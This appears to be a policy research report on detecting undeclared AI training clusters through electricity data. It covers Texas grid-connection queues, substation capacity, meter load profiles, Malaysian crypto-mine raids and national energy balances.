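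Some researchers have proposed other signs to look for. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, calculated that the motors of 1,000 centrifuges should produce radio waves detectable 0.5 to 3 km away if the plant has no shielding. That could confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but the range is too short for a practical search of a whole country. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6*, proposed searching for particles released by the plants that convert uranium into gas for the centrifuges, because those plants may be easier to detect than the centrifuges.

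The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins accepts most of Kemp's argument but is less worried about its implications. He points out that almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that only nine members are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining. All but Iraq and Syria gave it up well before they had a weapon. In his view, treaties work mainly because most members benefit from them, even if inspectors can't find everything. However, nine is a minimum, because the count leaves out undetected programs.

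AI differs from enrichment in ways that help a verifier. Training a frontier model still takes tens of megawatts, over a thousand times the load of the small centrifuge plant. Better chips also reduce electricity use gradually. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, it would take almost 12 years to match the fiftyfold difference between diffusion and centrifuges. No small team could make advanced AI chips, whereas Kemp's chapter describes small teams building simple centrifuges with ordinary machine tools, so tracking chips from the factory should work better than controlling the parts for simple centrifuges.

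But the advantage in electricity use disappears under the strictest draft, because a 90-day training run at the draft's limit would draw less than the 4 MW that Union Carbide expected in 1960 for a small centrifuge plant.

### Hidden cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency miners run specialized computers that make huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle and earn coins for correct answers. Like an AI cluster, a mine turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its owner has little reason ever to switch it off. But a mine is easier to split up because its machines hardly need to communicate. An owner can spread them across dozens of houses, whereas the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data.

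China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, but some miners continued in secret. In University of Cambridge data, China's share of Bitcoin mining fell to almost nothing that summer, then returned to a substantial level within months. The researchers got this data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards, and inferred location from members' internet addresses. Miners can easily disguise those addresses, so the sudden fall and recovery may partly reflect how they connected rather than how many machines were running. The scale of mining after the ban was revealed by this internet data, not by electricity records. A secret AI project would have no reason to join a public pool, so a verifier could not expect similar evidence.

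Malaysia's police and national utility, Tenaga Nasional, have spent years raiding cryptocurrency mines that steal power by bypassing the meter or tapping the lines. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) reports the totals announced by the deputy home minister, Shamsul Anuar Nasarah. ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) gives the full figures of 75,578 machines seized in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026. Malaysia's energy ministry has linked about $1.1 billion in losses over five years to some 14,000 illegal sites. Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the theft as a regional problem that strains national grids.

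These totals average about 25 machines per raid. If each draws 3 kW, a reasonable figure for a modern mining machine, the average raid removed a load of about 75 kW, as much as 37 to 50 H100s would use with cooling. Some sites are smaller. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) describes an operation that had run for about a month with 71 machines at four addresses, or about 54 kW at each. So investigators have repeatedly found computing sites far below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder.

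Together the mines used much more power. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1.1 billion would buy 11,000 GWh, equivalent to a constant 250 MW for five years. That is about four or five times the load of the 10²⁶ training run. A utility can hardly overlook a loss of that size, but it still has to find the customers responsible, which in Malaysia has taken thousands of raids.

These successes are a poor guide to finding hidden AI compute, because the miners were stealing electricity. Utilities have a strong financial motive to find theft, and they can detect it by measuring the electricity entering a neighborhood and subtracting what customers' meters record. Some of the difference is energy lost as heat in the wires, but an unusually large gap suggests theft. The utility can then check smaller and smaller parts of the network until it finds the source.

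When an operator pays for all the electricity it uses, the utility has no loss to investigate. Malaysia's raids provide almost no evidence about such operators, because they target electricity theft rather than mining itself. Nobody knows how many paying miners have hidden their business from the authorities, so there is no detection rate to apply to AI. A secret government project would almost certainly pay for its electricity, because the savings from theft would be tiny compared with the cost of its chips and the risk of discovery.

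A verifier looking for paid-for but undeclared use would have to check whether a customer's consumption fits its supposed business. The name on the account may not help much. Yahya (2026), in *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB*, reports that Tenaga Nasional sought hundreds of thousands of ringgit from a landlord over Bitcoin mining at a rental house. The utility could identify the property and its owner, but the owner was not necessarily the miner.

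Even an openly declared cryptocurrency mine may later be converted to another use. ChinaTechNews.com reports that American mining companies, including CleanSpark and MARA, are converting sites with large grid connections into AI data centers. The new computers could use the same connection and draw a similar amount of power, so a verifier who had listed the site as a mine might see no change in its total electricity use. An inspector inside the building would notice immediately, because Bitcoin mining machines can't train AI models and would have to be replaced.

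## Can grid connection requests and new substations give early warning?

A connection request can reveal a site before it opens, whereas the Soviet enrichment plants and the cryptocurrency mines were already running when investigators measured their electricity use. A customer that wants tens or hundreds of megawatts from the grid has to apply, often years ahead, because the utility may first need to build a substation or new lines. For commercial projects in the United States, the application is probably the earliest useful sign in the electricity records.

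This early warning has serious gaps, though. Developers have asked for far more power than they are likely to use, and the applicant may not be the company that will use the computers. A cluster big enough to break most of the proposed limits can also be too small for the special rules on large loads.

### From application to first power

The grid connection process in Texas is unusually well documented. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates most of the state's grid, and its *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes how a "large load", a site with a peak demand of at least 75 MW, is connected to the grid.

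1. The customer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines and pays a fee. It gives its peak demand, the type of load and the date it wants power, along with a schedule of how its demand will grow as the site fills up. The transmission company notifies ERCOT, which assigns the project a number.
2. The transmission company studies whether the grid can carry the load, both normally and when equipment fails. ERCOT has 10 business days to review the draft, can take another 20, and then has 10 more for the final version. If another big project nearby becomes firm in the meantime, the engineers may have to redo the study.
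3. After ERCOT approves the study, the customer has 180 days to sign the agreements, provide financial security for the new equipment and tell the transmission company to start building. ERCOT can cancel projects that miss this deadline.
4. The transmission company builds the connection, and ERCOT adds the site to the computer model that its operators use to monitor the grid.
5. Before the site receives its first power (energization), ERCOT checks that live measurements of its load are working. It then monitors whether the site keeps to the agreed schedule.

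ERCOT has since changed the second step. It will study many requests together under rules that Texas regulators approved in June 2026, as described in ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), told state legislators that the first batch, Batch Zero, would give each project a number of megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* gives April 2027 as the deadline for the results. Anyone with access to the results could see how much power each large site is expected to have up to five years later.

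The warning a verifier gets depends on which step it can observe.

| Step | What the records contain | Who can see them | Warning before operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Megawatts, location, type of load, start date | Utility and ERCOT | Often about two years |
| Study | Electrical model of the site, new lines needed | Utility and ERCOT | Somewhat less |
| Agreement | Contracts, financial security, order to start building | Utility and ERCOT | At least the time needed to build the connection |
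| Construction | Permits, the substation and lines themselves | Anyone with satellite images; often the public | Months to years |
| Energization | Live measurements of the load | Utility and ERCOT | None |

The first estimate comes from the dates that applicants request. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that most of the large loads under study in October 2025 had requested start dates no later than the second quarter of 2028, though some dates were as late as 2031. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. A smaller site could take less time.

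The public sees much less than the utility does. ERCOT publishes a monthly chart of total megawatts at each stage, without identifying individual projects. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) shows that the queue shrank slightly in early 2026 because of cancellations, but not which projects dropped out. Confidentiality law determines who besides the utility may read the full applications. Even these may not identify the company behind a project, because developers often apply through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name or use a code name while they negotiate for land.

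### How much of the demand is real?

The Texas queue has grown so fast that its size is a poor guide to future construction. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that it grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026) put it at 438 GW in June 2026. By August it had reached about 474 GW, more than five times the record demand on the Texas grid, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

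Data centers make up about 90% of the requested power, or about 425 GW. That is about 20 times the combined facility power of the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI listed worldwide in late 2026.

Developers will never build much of the capacity they request. An application is cheap compared with a data center, so a developer can apply in several places and build wherever it can get power first. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT has said its demand forecasts are wrong because of the large number of requests. By November 2025, the large loads that had started running since 2022 came to 5.3 GW, or about 2% of the total in ERCOT's connection process. That percentage understates the share of projects that will be built, because most of the others were recent applications with opening dates still years away.

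Each project's progress is a better guide. Vegas's breakdown for July 28, 2026 covers 688 projects requesting about 498 GW, a little more than the governor's figure. Of these, 315 projects requesting 274 GW lacked a study that would qualify them for Batch Zero. Another 47, requesting 20 GW, had a study but missed the deadline for a dynamic model, a simulation of how the site's equipment would react to disturbances on the grid. That left 326 projects and about 205 GW. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a much smaller figure from the research firm BNEF, which counted only the data center load that a state audit might delay. BNEF's figure is about a tenth of what developers had requested, though it isn't a forecast of what they will build.

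Speculative requests mostly lengthen a verifier's list, since a project that is never built can't house hidden chips. The verifier could set aside the 315 projects without a qualifying study and check them again when they made progress. If it waited until customers had provided financial security, it would have fewer sites to investigate and still have as much warning as the construction period allowed.

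### What applicants have to disclose

In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which tightened the rules for loads above 75 MW. According to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, applicants must show that they own, lease or otherwise control the site, pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, and make a financial commitment toward the grid equipment they need. They must also disclose backup generators and any "substantially similar" connection requests.

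The last requirement should help a verifier recognize duplicates, but it may have loopholes. A committee version of the Texas bill required applicants to disclose only similar requests within Texas and let them withhold or anonymize commercially sensitive details. If the final law works the same way, a company that applies for the same project in Texas and Ohio wouldn't have to disclose the Ohio request.

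The study fee is too small to discourage many people. Epoch AI put the typical cost of an AI data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so even a 75 MW site would cost over $2 billion. Fees elsewhere may be higher. In comments on the Texas rules, the power company NRG (2025) cites a proposal by the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison for a $1 million deposit on loads of up to 200 MW. That deposit is still small compared with the cost of the chips. Financial security for lines and transformers should be a better test of whether a project is serious, because the amount rises with the power requested.

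Texas's Public Utility Commission adopted its connection standards in September 2026. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee from its March proposal and gave projects more time to start drawing power. Both changes make it easier for developers to continue speculative projects. A separate rule governs which projects ERCOT may count in its demand forecasts. According to slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), that rule is meant to exclude "phantom" load, using evidence such as financial commitments and control of a site.

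On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a connection through ERCOT. Each one has to report its "ownership and controlling interests", its expected annual and peak electricity use, any power plant of its own, and its water use and cooling technology. Interconnection.fyi, a newsletter about grid connections, reports that ERCOT will collect this information from computing loads of 25 MW and above.

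A verifier could use these answers about ownership to expose a shell company, and could use satellite images to check whether the cooling equipment matched the stated load. But knowing who owned a building would not necessarily reveal who rented it or what the tenant's chips were doing.

The governor wanted the audit finished before any project moved forward, but the law firm Pillsbury reports that regulators let ERCOT keep processing requests in the meantime. ERCOT planned to file its findings on December 10, 2026 (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

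National rules are less advanced. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states but has little authority over the Texas grid. Walton reported in June that FERC had told grid operators to write their own rules for large loads. Thresholds and application forms are therefore likely to differ by region, and a verifier may have to combine data from several queues to find a developer's duplicate requests.

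### What the queue would miss

Most applications in the Texas queue are openly for data centers, so a data center application isn't suspicious by itself. A hidden AI project might appear as another kind of customer, or as an ordinary data center with an undisclosed user. It could also be too small to be in the queue.

ERCOT has its own reasons to want accurate descriptions, because data centers and cryptocurrency mines tend to disconnect suddenly when the grid's voltage dips, which can make a disturbance worse. It therefore asks about their equipment and tests a model of each site before letting it connect. If a customer changes from one type of load to another, such as from a data center to a hydrogen plant, the transmission company has to tell ERCOT and may have to repeat the study. An operator that described its servers as a hydrogen plant would therefore have to give engineers a false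 model, and the site's reaction to a voltage dip might expose the deception.

About 10% of the power requested in Texas, or 47 GW, is for something other than data centers. At the average project size in Vegas's breakdown, that is about 65 projects, few enough for inspectors to visit each one that gets built.

An ordinary data center with a secret user is harder to recognize, because the connection application can be accurate about the building and its electrical equipment. The dynamic model would probably look much the same whether the site ran a permitted AI service or forbidden training. In this case the verifier needs ownership records, leases and, eventually, access to the site.

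The size threshold may be the biggest gap. ERCOT counts a site as a large load at 75 MW, which could supply 37,500 to 50,000 H100s at 1.5 to 2.0 kW each. The 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would draw 50 to 65 MW, so it could take place at a site below that threshold. Spread over a year, the same run would also fall below the audit's 25 MW threshold. The next table compares the two thresholds with the proposed limits on clusters.

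| Threshold | H100s it could supply | Proposed cluster bans it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 75 MW (ERCOT's large-load process) | 37,500–50,000 | Aguirre's, at about 100,000 H100e |
| 25 MW (Texas audit of computing sites) | 12,500–16,700 | Aguirre's, but not Miotti's at about 10,000 H100e |

A smaller site still has to apply to its local utility, but a verifier would have to collect this information from many utilities instead of one grid operator. Until December 2025, ERCOT's large-load process also covered loads of 20 MW or more that shared a site with a power plant. The new rules set the threshold at 75 MW for all loads.

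The 75 MW threshold also applies to expansions, so a customer already on the grid needs a new large-load study only if it raises its peak demand by at least that much or connects at a different point on the network. An existing factory could add a cluster for the 10²⁶ run without meeting either condition. To detect this, a verifier would need to compare the site's load before and after, or ask the utility about smaller increases. Sites that generate all their own power may never enter the queue.

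### Reading capacity from substations and lines

Secrecy about an application doesn't hide the equipment that follows. A power line has a maximum load, which an analyst can estimate from its voltage and the current that its wires can safely carry:

- maximum power = √3 × voltage × current × power factor

The √3 arises because transmission lines carry alternating current on three sets of wires. The power factor accounts for current that flows without delivering useful power, and is close to 1 for a modern data center. The table gives examples, assuming plausible current limits and a power factor of 0.95.

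| Line voltage | Assumed current limit | Maximum power | H100s with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.5 kV | 600 amps | 34 MW | 17,000–23,000 |
| 138 kV | 1,000 amps | 227 MW | 114,000–151,000 |
| 345 kV | 2,000 amps | 1,135 MW | 568,000–757,000 |

An analyst can roughly estimate a power line's voltage from the size of its towers and the spacing between its wires. OpenStreetMap, a public map made by volunteers, also includes many power lines and often their voltages, though its coverage varies by location. The maximum current a line can carry is harder to judge from above because it depends on the type of wire and the weather.

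Transformer capacity is a second limit on how much power a site can draw. Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and one MVA can deliver at most one megawatt. Suppose a substation has three 100 MVA transformers. If the operator keeps one as a spare, the site can draw about 190 MW, enough for 95,000 to 127,000 H100s. If it uses all three, the site can draw 285 MW, enough for up to 190,000. An analyst who didn't know about the spare could therefore overestimate the site's power by half, and uncertainty about the type of chip would add to the error. The site might also have no chips at all, because utilities often install equipment for customers who haven't arrived yet.

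This makes grid equipment better for ruling sites out than for measuring them. A building served by a single 34.5 kV line with the current limit in the table can't run 100,000 H100s unless it has another source of power. A new 345 kV substation beside a warehouse is worth investigating, and other equipment can help narrow the estimate. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) tracked the size of OpenAI's largest cluster by watching the construction of its generators and evaporation towers. They mention backup generators of 2 to 3 MW each, so a 60 MW site with full backup would need 20 to 30 of them, which should be easy to count in a good satellite image.

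Construction can also show how large a site will become. In November 2025, Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company statements to forecast that xAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026. A year later, it estimated the site's capacity at 1.475 million. Both figures are Epoch AI's own estimates, and the case is a favorable one because xAI had publicized the project. Still, it suggests that an analyst who knows about a site can predict its size well before the chips are running.

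The method fails when a site needs no new connection. A closed aluminum smelter, for instance, may still have lines and transformers for several hundred megawatts, so a 60 MW cluster could start up there without a new line or substation. Existing cryptocurrency mines present the same problem. But only a limited number of disused industrial sites have connections this large, so a verifier could list them in advance and watch for new cooling equipment, which a smelter's old buildings would not have had.

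### When the state owns the grid

Commercial developers in Texas enter the queue because they have few other ways to get a large amount of power quickly. A government that controls the grid company doesn't need to use the queue for a secret project. State-owned companies run China's grid, for example, so the government could have one of them connect a site without a public application. It could also move the site ahead of other customers, which would shorten the time between the decision to build and when the site starts receiving power.

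Even a secret project would produce some paperwork, because someone still has to check that the grid can carry the load, order transformers and tell the control room what to expect. Outsiders may occasionally see part of this. If the grid company buys equipment through public tenders, a tender could list a transformer's rating and the substation it is for. A local planning notice might give the route of a new line. Neither would be likely to mention AI, and a government could exempt a secret project from publication.

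The most useful part of Charles Reeves's work on the Urals grid for finding hidden compute was that he noticed substations no nearby city needed. An analyst could similarly use satellite images to compare each new substation with the homes and factories around it. In a country that builds as much as China does, many substations will look too large because planners expect a district to grow. The analyst would have to check again after a year or two to see whether ordinary customers had arrived, and by then a hidden cluster might have finished its first training run.

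I expect a verifier would get about two years' warning of a commercial American site above 75 MW if it could read the grid connection applications, and perhaps a year if it could only observe construction.

Outsiders could see a secret state project's grid connection applications only through espionage or a treaty right, so the first warning would usually come when construction becomes visible. A site that reused an old connection might give no warning.

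An agreement could make early warning more likely by requiring each party to declare every new or enlarged connection above a certain size, such as 25 MW, whatever its purpose. The verifier could then compare satellite images with the declarations instead of guessing which substations served AI, and any undeclared large connection would justify an inspection. The parties would also have to declare unused capacity at existing sites, since new construction would not reveal a cluster that moved into an old smelter.

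## Can meter records tell a data center from other large users?

A cluster in an old smelter may not need a new connection, but the utility still has to measure its electricity use. Meters for large customers record the energy delivered in each hour, half-hour or quarter-hour. Dividing that energy by the length of the interval gives the average power, so a 15-minute reading of 2.5 MWh means an average of 10 MW. A year of 15-minute readings (35,040 in total) forms a load profile, which shows when a customer uses power as well as how much.

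A data center's load profile is very different from that of an office or a school, but it is much harder to distinguish from those of other sites that run all night.

### The profile of a data center

Most commercial buildings use far less power at night, but data centers use almost as much as during the day. UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the surrounding regions, publishes half-hourly data for data centers in its area. Prismatic Labs' *The Cloud Kettle Index* calculates from 96 of these sites that the weekday load varies by at most 5.8% over the day and is 3.9% lower overnight than at midday. These figures are averages, so a single site could vary more. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright et al., 2026) describes a similar analysis by ERCOT, which found that data centers used for storage had a steady load, while those used for cloud computing followed the daily rise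 and fall of demand on the whole grid.

An AI site that answers users' questions is busier when the users are awake, whereas training has no such rhythm. Meier and colleagues report that equipment failures can stop and restart training tens of times a day, suddenly cutting the load by 30–50%. Meter data mostly smooths out these drops. If 40% of the load disappears for three minutes, the 15-minute reading falls by 8% and the hourly reading by 2%. A secret training cluster could therefore have a flatter hourly profile than a commercial AI service.

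Load factor, which is average load divided by peak load, varies among data centers, so it is a less reliable way to identify them than often assumed. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) assumes 90% for data centers. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates an AI site with 100 MW of IT capacity and gets 94.7% with steady use, or 84.7% if use rises during business hours. *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, 2026) derives British and American profiles for large data centers from historical data. The two profiles have very different load factors and fluctuations, and the British one is steadier.

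Growth can also make the annual load factor misleading. A site whose load rises evenly from 20 to 60 MW over a year has a load factor of 67%, even if its load is flat within each day. A verifier who searched for annual load factors of 90% would miss it. Calculating a load factor for each week would avoid most of this problem.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) points out that a data center's total power use changes over the year even if its computers draw a constant load, because cooling depends on the weather. If a site has 10 MW of computers and normally uses 1 MW for cooling, doubling the cooling power in a heat wave raises the total by 9%. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* found pronounced spikes at small British sites during the heat waves of July and August 2025. Offices and hospitals also use more power in hot weather, but their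 loads fall further at night than a data center's.

A new data center's load also tends to rise in steps as the operator fills one hall after another. FactSet's *ERCOT Prices Remain Steady Despite Record Load* (2026) reports that the highest hourly loads at two substations beside OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene rose by a combined 400 MW between 2025 and 2026. The same data showed increases from a gas export terminal and a steel mill, so a step alone doesn't identify a data center.

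Computer Weekly links a jagged rise in load in late 2025 to the opening of a 16 MW cluster of NVIDIA Blackwell chips in Surrey. The timing fits, but UK Power Networks removes the sites' names and publishes each load only as a percentage of the connection's capacity. That percentage can fall when a customer books more capacity, even if its power use hasn't changed. Without site names and loads in megawatts, an outsider can't confirm which cluster caused the rise.

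### Unused capacity

Meter data can also correct estimates of computing capacity that are based on the size of a site's grid connection. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, examines meter data from 54 data centers and cryptocurrency mines in Texas. Among the sites with the longest records, the highest load leveled off after two years at an average of 40–50% of the approved connection. The average daily peak was about 20% of the approved connection for most of the first three years, then rose gradually to 30%.

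At those rates, a site with a 100 MW connection would peak at 40 to 50 MW, enough for about 20,000 to 33,000 H100s with cooling. At full capacity, the connection could supply 50,000 to 67,000. Computer Weekly found that load at the British sites averaged just over 20% of booked capacity, but this isn't directly comparable with the Texas figures, which are for peak load. These averages may not hold for new AI sites. The Texas averages cover only sites that had operated for at least four and a half years by August 2025, so they opened before the AI boom. Only six of the 54 sites were large AI data centers.

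At least half of those six began running computers as soon as they received power, but the slowest quarter took almost two years or longer. So a building that has used little electricity since its connection opened could still become a large AI site.

### Which other customers look similar

The next table compares the typical profiles of other large customers. The profiles for industrial sites and telephone exchanges are based on how the equipment generally works, and individual sites will differ.

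| Customer | Typical hourly profile | Possible difference from a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | Steady, with sudden cuts | Cuts often coincide with high power prices |
| Aluminum smelter | Almost constant all year | Little response to weather |
| Chip factory | Steady day and night | Few obvious differences; air conditioning also follows the weather |
| Cold store | Runs all night, higher in hot weather | Stronger response to weather and deliveries |
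| Telephone exchange | Steady day and night | Usually a much smaller load |
| Steel mill with electric furnaces | Large swings as each batch melts | Rarely flat for long |

A steel mill is easy to rule out, but an hourly profile of electricity use may not reliably distinguish a chip factory from a data center of the same size. The factory's clean rooms need constant air conditioning, and its machines run around the clock.

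Cryptocurrency mines are easier to recognize because miners often switch off when electricity is expensive. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) describes sharp afternoon drops in their load from June to September, when Texas bases some transmission charges on a customer's load at each month's peak. Data centers respond less to prices because, as Meier and colleagues explain, computing earns them much more than cutting their load would save.

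This difference could help expose the conversions of mines to AI described earlier. If a declared mine stopped cutting its load on afternoons when power is expensive, a verifier would have a reason to inspect it.

The sign isn't conclusive in either direction. Butler found that mines cut their load less on summer days when nobody expected a monthly peak. Some data centers voluntarily reduced their load during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Energy Connects' *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026). A secret AI project could also pause on the same afternoons as a mine and lose a few hours of computing, so continued cuts wouldn't prove that a site was still a mine.

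### From known sites to unknown ones

No published study seems to have tested how reliably meter data alone can distinguish data centers from other large customers. The studies of Britain and Texas started with sites that had already been identified by other means. UK Power Networks found its data centers through desk research, addresses and outside sources, and ERCOT's staff told Rosenberg and colleagues what type each site was. These studies describe the meter records of known data centers, but a verifier also needs to know how many other customers have records that look the same.

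The closest work sorts customers into groups without identifying what each one does. *A multi-level load shape clustering and disaggregation approach*, by Murthy, Gerke and colleagues, used meter data from more than 350,000 customers in California to produce typical electricity-use profiles for over 5,000 groups of customers. A verifier could use similar methods to find a supposed warehouse that uses electricity like a data center, although the study did not test this.

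Grid operators may have little need to distinguish data centers from other large users. *Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying customers above 50 MW by size, by how quickly their load varies and by how easily they can reduce it, because these characteristics affect grid stability. Under this scheme, a data center and a factory can belong to the same class.

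### Where power monitoring fails

Koopmanschap and Barten assess power monitoring at four cluster sizes, with and without active attempts at concealment. The loads in the table use their conversion of about 1 kW per H100e.

| Cluster size | Continuous load | Similar sites | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Not estimated | Works | Partly works |
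| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 335–1,325 data centers above this size worldwide | Partly works | Fails |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above this size | Partly works | Fails |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 data centers above this size, plus millions of US businesses | Fails | Fails |

The counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who gave the range of 335 to 1,325 as a 70% confidence interval. They thought this range was probably too low because it left out some corporate and Chinese sites. The industry has grown a great deal since then, so the true number is probably higher now.

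Clusters of 10,000 and 1,000 H100e receive the same rating, but the work required differs greatly. The smaller cluster could have twenty times as many similar data centers. The conclusion about concealment depends mainly on the possibility that a site generates its own power. On-site generation would defeat a search of utility meters but would not necessarily hide the fuel or the generators.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the range of possible concealment is very uncertain. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, although power monitoring depends on utilities' cooperation. Their estimate that detection becomes much harder below 10,000 H100e rests on a single source, Joshua Clymer's public analysis of satellite images. Clymer's classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites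 are too few to set a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centers.

### A screening example

The low base rate of hidden sites limits even a good test. Suppose a country has 5,000 steady loads above 10 MW after a verifier has set aside all the declared data centers. Two of the 5,000 are hidden data centers. A test based on meter data catches 90% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These rates are invented for illustration. The expected results are:

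- hidden sites flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- other sites flagged: 4,998 × 0.05 = about 250
- chance that a flagged site is hidden: 1.8 ÷ 251.7 = about 0.7%

The test raises the chance that a flagged site is a hidden data center from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 140. Inspectors would still have to visit about 140 sites for each hidden one they found.

The test would produce many more false leads if the verifier hadn't removed the declared data centers first. If 1,000 of the 5,000 loads were ordinary data centers, a test that recognized 90% of data centers would flag 900 of them. It would also flag about 200 of the other customers, for a total of about 1,100 false leads.

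A customer register, which lists what each large customer does, could shorten the list further. Suppose inspectors have confirmed the business of 4,500 customers, leaving 500 unexplained loads that include both hidden sites. The verifier could also add a second test, such as a search for cooling equipment in satellite images. The table assumes that this test has the same error rates as the first and that the two tests' errors are independent.

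| Method | Sites to inspect | Hidden sites among them | Chance that each is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 5,000 | 2 | 0.04% |
| Meter test | 252 | 1.8 | 0.7% |
| Register, then meter test | 27 | 1.8 | 7% |
| Both tests | 14 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Register, then both tests | 3 | 1.6 | 57% |

Requiring a site to fail both tests lowers the chance of catching both hidden sites from 81% with the meter test alone to 66%.

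It is also optimistic to assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Cryptocurrency mines and cold stores have both steady loads and large cooling systems, so the tests may wrongly flag the same sites. If the satellite test cleared only half of the 250 false leads, about 125 would remain, and the chance that a given flagged site was a hidden data center would be 1.3%. A register is especially useful here because inspectors can use it to rule out mines and cold stores that both tests would flag.

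Parts of such a register already exist. ERCOT (2025) has a confidential list of customer types that separates AI, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, but it covers only customers that have registered to adjust their load for the grid. In a breakdown of observed demand, Butler could assign about 18,000 MW to particular industries, but another 24,000 MW came from local utilities whose customers' types ERCOT didn't know. The 24,000 MW probably includes many homes and small businesses. To build a complete register, ERCOT would need those utilities to identify their large customers.

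A register could also make a hidden site harder to find if the verifier trusted its entries without checking them. In the example, a false entry for one of the two sites would remove it from the search before any test. A verifier could reduce this risk by comparing each customer's profile with those of other customers in the same business. If a 10 MW site registered as a cold store used no extra power in a heat wave, it would warrant an inspection even if its paperwork was in order.

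## Can national electricity statistics reveal an unexplained load?

Utilities rarely publish a customer's meter readings, but most governments publish how much electricity their countries generate and use. A foreign analyst could subtract the known uses from the supply and look for an unexplained remainder. The CIA tried something similar in the 1950s, when its second team estimated generation in the Urals and deducted ordinary consumption.

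National electricity statistics can reveal a load that is missing from the consumption figures. A hidden data center that pays its bills is usually included in those figures, because the utility has recorded its electricity under another type of business. To find it, an analyst has to look for unusual growth in that category, which is only practical in a small country or for a very large load.

### The energy balance

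Statisticians compare a country's supply and use of electricity in an energy balance. Whatever remains is the residual, also called the statistical difference:

- residual = generation + imports − exports − losses − recorded consumption

A grid stores almost no electricity apart from what batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs hold, so the residual would be close to zero if every figure were right, but the figures differ in quality.

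| Term | Where the figure comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Meters at power plants | Small or privately owned generators may go unreported |
| Imports and exports | Meters on cross-border lines | Few problems, since both countries can read them |
| Losses | A calculation, often supply minus metered sales | Includes theft and the errors in other terms |
| Consumption by sector | Utility bills, sorted by type of customer | Wrong categories, estimated readings, late bills |

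Losses are the biggest obstacle to finding an unexplained load in national statistics. If statisticians calculate losses by subtracting sales from supply, they count any unrecorded use as losses, and the residual is zero by definition.

Suppose a country generates 10,000 GWh a year, loses 600 GWh in its wires and records 9,400 GWh of consumption. Someone then opens a secret 50 MW data center, which uses 438 GWh a year. The effect on the balance depends on how the site gets its power. (The table ignores the small extra loss in the wires.)

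| Source of power | Change in generation | Change in recorded consumption | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, billed as a cold store | +438 GWh | +438 GWh | 0 |
| Grid, bypassing the meter | +438 GWh | 0 | 438 GWh |
| Own power plant, fully reported as a factory's | +438 GWh | +438 GWh | 0 |
| Own power plant, unreported | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the site that bypasses the meter leaves a residual. If statisticians counted that residual as a loss, losses would rise from 6% to 9.9% of supply. Utilities notice electricity theft by cryptocurrency miners through the same kind of rise.

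A government could also leave a secret site's consumption out of the published balance and subtract the same amount from generation, so the figures would still add up. To detect this, an analyst would need a separate estimate of generation, for example from the number and size of the country's power plants.

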